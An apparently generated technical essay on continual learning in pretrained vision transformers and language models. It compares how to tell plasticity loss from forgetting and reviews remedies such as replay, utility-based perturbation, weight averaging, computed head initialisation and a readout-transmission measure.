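In a pretrained model, a successful reset does not prove plasticity loss, because restoring the pretrained values brings back general features as well as trainability. Reinitialising a few little-used units avoids this problem, but if it doesn't help, that is only weak evidence against plasticity loss. When Sun and colleagues tried it on a ViT over six task sequences, average accuracy changed by between −3.8 and +1.4 points, even though full resets had revealed a large plasticity loss in the same architecture. Training accuracy on a held-out task is a better guide in such cases.

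Refitting the head requires no backbone training, so it should be the first remedy for Model A, which learned its four tasks well and then lost 17.5 points. If average accuracy rises from 75.5% to 90%, the head was responsible for most of the loss. If it reaches only 79%, later training has probably damaged the features, and the next run should use a lower backbone learning rate or replay from the start. Loosening restrictions would probably make Model A worse.

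For Model B, which learned each task less well than the one before, the analyst can repeat task 4 without restrictions. If accuracy on task 4 rises from 62% to 93%, the restrictions were the cause. If it reaches only 66% while a fresh copy of the checkpoint reaches 94%, earlier training is the cause and a reset should help. Accuracy on tasks 1 to 3 will probably fall in this trial, but that doesn't count against the diagnosis.

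### How one remedy can worsen the other failure

A reset can erase what the network knows about old classes, while strong protection leaves little room for new learning.

Elsayed and Mahmood compared remedies for forgetting and plasticity loss in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*. They trained small networks on a million images, one at a time, and measured accuracy on each image before training on it. In one stream of handwritten digits, they shuffled the pixels every 5,000 images, which made the old features useless. Accuracy declined steadily over the 200 tasks with a version of EWC, which protects important weights, but stayed level with a method that shrinks the weights and adds noise.

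In another stream, the photographs stayed the same but the labels changed every 2,500 images, so old features were worth keeping. EWC was among the best methods on this stream, while shrinking and perturbing the weights kept accuracy steady but lower. Which of the two remedies worked better depended on which failure the stream produced.

### Why replay is an ambiguous test

Replay does three things at once. Stored images give old classes positive examples again, which reduces the head's bias. They also discourage backbone changes that would harm the old classes, and they put old and new classes in the same batches. An improvement from replay could therefore mean that the head was biased, that features were being lost, or that the model benefited from seeing old and new classes together.

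A failure is hard to interpret too. Marouf, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners*, list results for two replay methods on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images. DER++ replays stored images and also tries to reproduce the network's earlier outputs on them. BiC uses stored images both for replay and to correct the scores of new classes. Final accuracy after ten tasks (in %) was:

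| Training | Stored images | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Cars-196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fine-tuning | No | 88.86 | 71.80 | 68.07 | 49.74 |
| DER++ | Yes | 84.50 | 67.75 | 77.42 | 60.41 |
| BiC | Yes | 88.45 | 64.89 | 81.91 | 63.10 |
| SLCA (slow fine-tuning, corrected head) | No | 91.53 | 77.00 | 84.71 | 67.73 |

Replay added 9 to 14 points on birds and cars but lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. On ImageNet-R, one of those two, SLCA gained five points by correcting the head, without storing any images. An analyst who had tried only replay there might have wrongly concluded that old classes needed no help.

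Further runs can separate the effects. Suppose sequential training ends at 70% accuracy, and refitting the head with the stored images raises this to 82%, so the head accounts for 12 points. If replay throughout training reaches 88%, the other 6 points come from better features. To divide those 6 points, the analyst can use the stored images to fit a head on an ensemble of the backbones saved during the run without replay. If this reaches 85%, preventing forgetting accounts for about 3 points, and training on old and new data together probably accounts for the rest.

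The number of new images per step also needs to be the same with and without replay. In *A Good Start Matters*, each batch of 128 contains 64 old images and 64 new ones. With the same batch size and number of steps, a model without replay would train on twice as many new images, so lower learning accuracy under replay might only reflect less training on the new task.

### Protecting useful weights and perturbing the others

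Some methods try to treat both failures in one procedure. Elsayed and Mahmood proposed utility-based perturbed gradient descent (UPGD) in 2024. It defines the utility of a weight as the amount by which the loss would rise if the weight were zero. Computing this exactly would take an extra pass through the network for every weight, so the main experiments use a first-order approximation:

utility ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

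The method keeps a running average of this value for each weight, divides it by the largest average in the network, and applies a sigmoid function to get a scaled utility U between 0 and 1. The update is then

w ← w − α (∂L/∂w + ξ)(1 − U)

where α is the step size and ξ is random noise. Useful weights change less, which should reduce forgetting. Less useful ones receive more of both the gradient and the noise, which should keep them trainable.

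Suppose two weights both equal 0.5, with gradients that stay at −0.2 and +0.2. Their utilities are 0.1 and −0.1. If 0.1 is the largest utility in the network, the sigmoid gives U = 0.73 for the first weight and 0.27 for the second. Each step is scaled by 1 − U, so the first weight takes 27% of an ordinary step and the second takes 73%. A weight with zero utility takes 50%. Because the input to the sigmoid cannot exceed 1, even the most useful weight keeps moving at about a quarter of the normal rate, and a long enough sequence could still overwrite it.

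A variant applies the factor 1 − U to the noise but not to the gradient. Elsayed and Mahmood point out that this can help only with plasticity, since gradients can still freely change useful weights. The full method maintained its accuracy on the shuffled digits and kept improving when the labels changed. Across the test streams, it was among the best methods for reducing both failures.

Those results provide little evidence about how well a ViT retains old classes. The forgetting score in these experiments is the change in accuracy on incoming images between an early and a late stretch of the stream. A network scores better if it reuses old features on new tasks, but the experiments never retest it on the old tasks. None of the image classifiers was a transformer. The closest to the running example was a two-layer network on top of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50, so the backbone could not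 forget or lose plasticity.

### Averaging the weights of successive models

Weight averaging does have results on pretrained ViTs. In the simpler of two methods by Marouf and colleagues, called CoMA, the model trains freely on task t and reaches weights θ(t). The method then averages these with the weights it had before the task:

θ*(t) = λ θ(t) + (1 − λ) θ*(t−1)

Training on the next task starts from θ*(t). The average excludes the weight vectors of new classes because they have no earlier values.

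With λ = 0.4, the setting for the label-trained checkpoint, the model keeps 40% of the distance it moved during the task. This can be a good tradeoff if both losses are roughly quadratic, with the old loss at its minimum before the task and the new loss at its minimum after it. Damage to old tasks then grows with the square of the distance, so the shorter move causes only 0.4² = 16% of the damage of the full move. On the new task, 0.6² = 36% of the initial excess loss remains, so the model keeps 64% of the improvement.

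The second method, CoFiMA, gives each weight its own average. It uses the Fisher information F, the average squared gradient of the log-probabilities, to estimate how much a weight matters for a task:

θ*(t) = [λ F(t) θ(t) + (1 − λ) F(t−1) θ*(t−1)] / [λ F(t) + (1 − λ) F(t−1)]

If a weight moves from 1.0 to 1.5 during a task, a plain average with 60% on the old value and 40% on the new one gives 1.2. Fisher averaging also scales each value by its importance, so it gives 1.03 if the weight mattered nine times as much before the task as after it, and 1.43 if it mattered nine times as much after.

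Both methods reuse SLCA's learning rates and head correction, so SLCA is the right baseline (final accuracy in %):

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Cars-196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLCA | 91.53 | 77.00 | 84.71 | 67.73 |
| With plain averaging (CoMA) | 92.00 | 77.47 | 85.95 | 73.35 |
| With Fisher averaging (CoFiMA) | 92.77 | 78.25 | 87.11 | 76.96 |
| Joint training | 93.22 | 79.60 | 88.00 | 80.31 |

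Fisher averaging closed about 73% of the remaining gap to joint training on three datasets and 48% on ImageNet-R. Gains were similar on most other checkpoints, but accuracy fell slightly with DINOv2, where SLCA was already close to joint training.

Marouf and colleagues attribute the gains to a better balance between old and new classes, but they report only final accuracy and accuracy averaged over the sequence. Testing the newest task just before and after averaging the weights would show how much new learning is lost. Weight averaging could also slow plasticity loss by keeping the weights closer to the checkpoint, but none of these experiments tests that.

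A uniform average of all the tasks' models reached 61.68% on CIFAR-100 when each model started from the original checkpoint, and 91.69% when each started from the previous average. Models trained separately can end up far apart in weight space, with a region of high loss between them.

Training a separate model for each task prevents the task sequence from causing plasticity loss. *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging* (2026) fine-tunes a copy of the same CLIP checkpoint for each task and merges the copies one after another, so no copy trains on top of another task's weights. Yet with ViT-B/16, the best method's average accuracy was 85.3% for 8 tasks and 70.4% for 20, and every method had negative backward transfer as the sequence grew. For plain averaging of ViT-B/16 models, *Null-Space Filtering for Data-Free Continual Model Merging* (2025) reports backward transfer between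 −7.1 and −9.7 points. In this design, the accuracy losses come from combining the models, because each copy starts its task from the same weights.

### Giving new classes a better start

New classes can also learn slowly because their weight vectors in the head start at random values. The initial errors are large, and training spends its first steps correcting them. In *A Good Start Matters* (2025), Harun and Kanan instead compute the starting weights from the features of the new images:

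W = (1/C) Mᵀ (Σ + μμᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here C is the number of classes, the columns of M are the class averages, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance of all the features, and λ is a small penalty. When classes are of equal size, this is the ridge-regression head in another form, but it is used here only as a starting point for ordinary training.

They tested it on a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, which learned 365 scene classes in five tasks, with replay in every run. Before any training on the first task, the network classified none of the new test images correctly with random weights and 48.37% correctly with the computed weights. Accuracy on the ImageNet classes dropped from 78.23% to 75.83%, because the network could now mistake old classes for new ones.

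With cross-entropy training, 1,200 steps per task and the larger of two replay stores, the results were:

| Layers in training | Starting weights | New-task accuracy (%) | Old-task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | Random | 49.70 | 65.85 |
| Head only | Computed | 57.28 | 65.91 |
| Head and top layers | Random | 51.70 | 68.43 |
| Head and top layers | Computed | 59.60 | 68.11 |

These accuracies are averages over tests during training, so a faster start raises them even if the final accuracy is the same. When only the head was trained, starting from the computed weights took about a fifth as many steps as starting from random weights to reach 95% of the best new-task accuracy achieved from random weights. When the top layers were also trained, it took fewer than half as many.

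In the head-only experiment, the backbone was frozen, so it could not have lost plasticity, yet a poor starting head lowered new-task accuracy by more than seven points. A short training run can therefore make a slow-learning head look like a backbone that has become hard to train. If computed starting weights or a longer run remove the gap, no reset is necessary. Harun and Kanan did not test a ViT, but the formula needs only final-layer features, so it would be easy to try on one.

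### Deriving both failures from the same update

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, by Ren, Deng and colleagues in September 2026, derives forgetting and plasticity loss in language models from one calculation: how does a training step on one example change the prediction for another? Let g be the correct answer as a one-hot vector minus the predicted probabilities, and h the final features. Let W be the readout, the language model's equivalent of a head, with one row for each possible token. For a small step on example u, the log-probability of the correct answer for example o changes by about

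η [ (g_o · g_u)(h_o · h_u) + (Wᵀg_o)ᵀ J_o J_uᵀ (Wᵀg_u) ]

where J describes how the features respond to changes in the backbone weights. The first term is the effect of changing the readout, and the second is the effect of changing the backbone. If o is an old example and the total is negative, the step causes some forgetting. If o and u are the same example, the total measures how well the model learns from it. A decline in that value over a long sequence, for errors of the same size, is plasticity loss.

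Every error signal must pass through the readout to reach the backbone. Ren and colleagues therefore measure readout transmission, the strength of the signal after the readout relative to its strength before:

R = average of ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

Suppose a model gives a fox image probabilities of 0.5 for fox and 0.5 for cat. If the fox weight vector is (0, 1) and the cat weight vector is (1, 0), R is 1. If the fox vector turns towards the cat vector and becomes (0.8, 0.6), R falls to 0.2. If the vectors become identical, R is zero and the backbone receives no signal for telling the classes apart, however large the error is.

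To test the idea, Ren and colleagues trained language models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text. At several checkpoints, they measured R and then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, programming and general questions. R fell for all three tasks, and later checkpoints learned them more slowly. Neither change occurred for further biomedical text.

Restoring the readout to its original values before fine-tuning recovered part of the lost learning speed. Also resetting the last four layers improved it only modestly further. Across models, tasks and checkpoints, the relative fall in R had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the benefit of restoring the readout, or 0.73 with the biomedical text excluded.

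The correlation supports a bottleneck in the readout but doesn't rule out other explanations. Longer training could increase both quantities for separate reasons. The original readout may also hold knowledge about mathematics or programming that the biomedical training overwrote. Restoring that readout would then reverse some forgetting, so the measured benefit, a smaller area under the loss curve, would reflect a better starting point as well as faster learning.

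The cause of the fall in R is also unclear. The proof assumes that something shrinks the readout slightly at each step, while training restores only the directions that the current task uses. R followed almost the same path with and without weight decay, so weight decay, the obvious candidate, does not seem to explain the fall. Ren and colleagues suggest that some other limit on the readout's growth could have the same effect, but do not identify its source.

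### Adapting the measure to a growing head

A class-incremental ViT adds weight vectors at every task, whereas a language model keeps the same output tokens throughout training. R for a new task therefore depends partly on how the new vectors are initialized. If they start at zero, Wᵀg for a new image is a sum of only the old class vectors, each multiplied by minus its probability. The first step then pushes the image's features away from the old classes without pulling them towards their own class. If the new vectors start at random values, they add an arbitrary direction to Wᵀg.

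A fair comparison between checkpoints requires the same held-out classes each time and the same rule for computing their starting vectors, such as least squares. R must also be corrected for vector length, because doubling every weight in the head quadruples R without changing any direction. New classes have no original weights to restore, so the intervention would have to replace the head with a refitted one.

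Ren and colleagues found that a related remedy, skipping updates with very large errors, reduced abrupt forgetting, but it would need more care in a growing head. They measured error size by ‖g‖², which ranges from 0 to 2. Skipping updates above 1.5 or 1.8 changed mathematics accuracy by at most 2.6 points, but a limit of 1.0 severely reduced new learning. In a growing head, an image from a new class may start with a probability of 0.01 for its own class and 0.95 for an old one. Its ‖g‖² is about 1.88, so even a limit of 1.8 would block the update the new class needs. Computed starting weights for the new class would reduce this conflict.

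To check for a readout bottleneck in a ViT, the analyst can run the held-out-task test twice, once with a new head on each checkpoint and once with the old head extended to the held-out classes, scoring only those classes both times. The new head removes any obstruction in the old one. Running both versions on the pretrained checkpoint, with a head fitted to the old classes serving as its old head, controls for the larger number of outputs. If the later checkpoint learns more slowly than the pretrained one only when it keeps its old head, refitting that head is worth trying before resetting the backbone.
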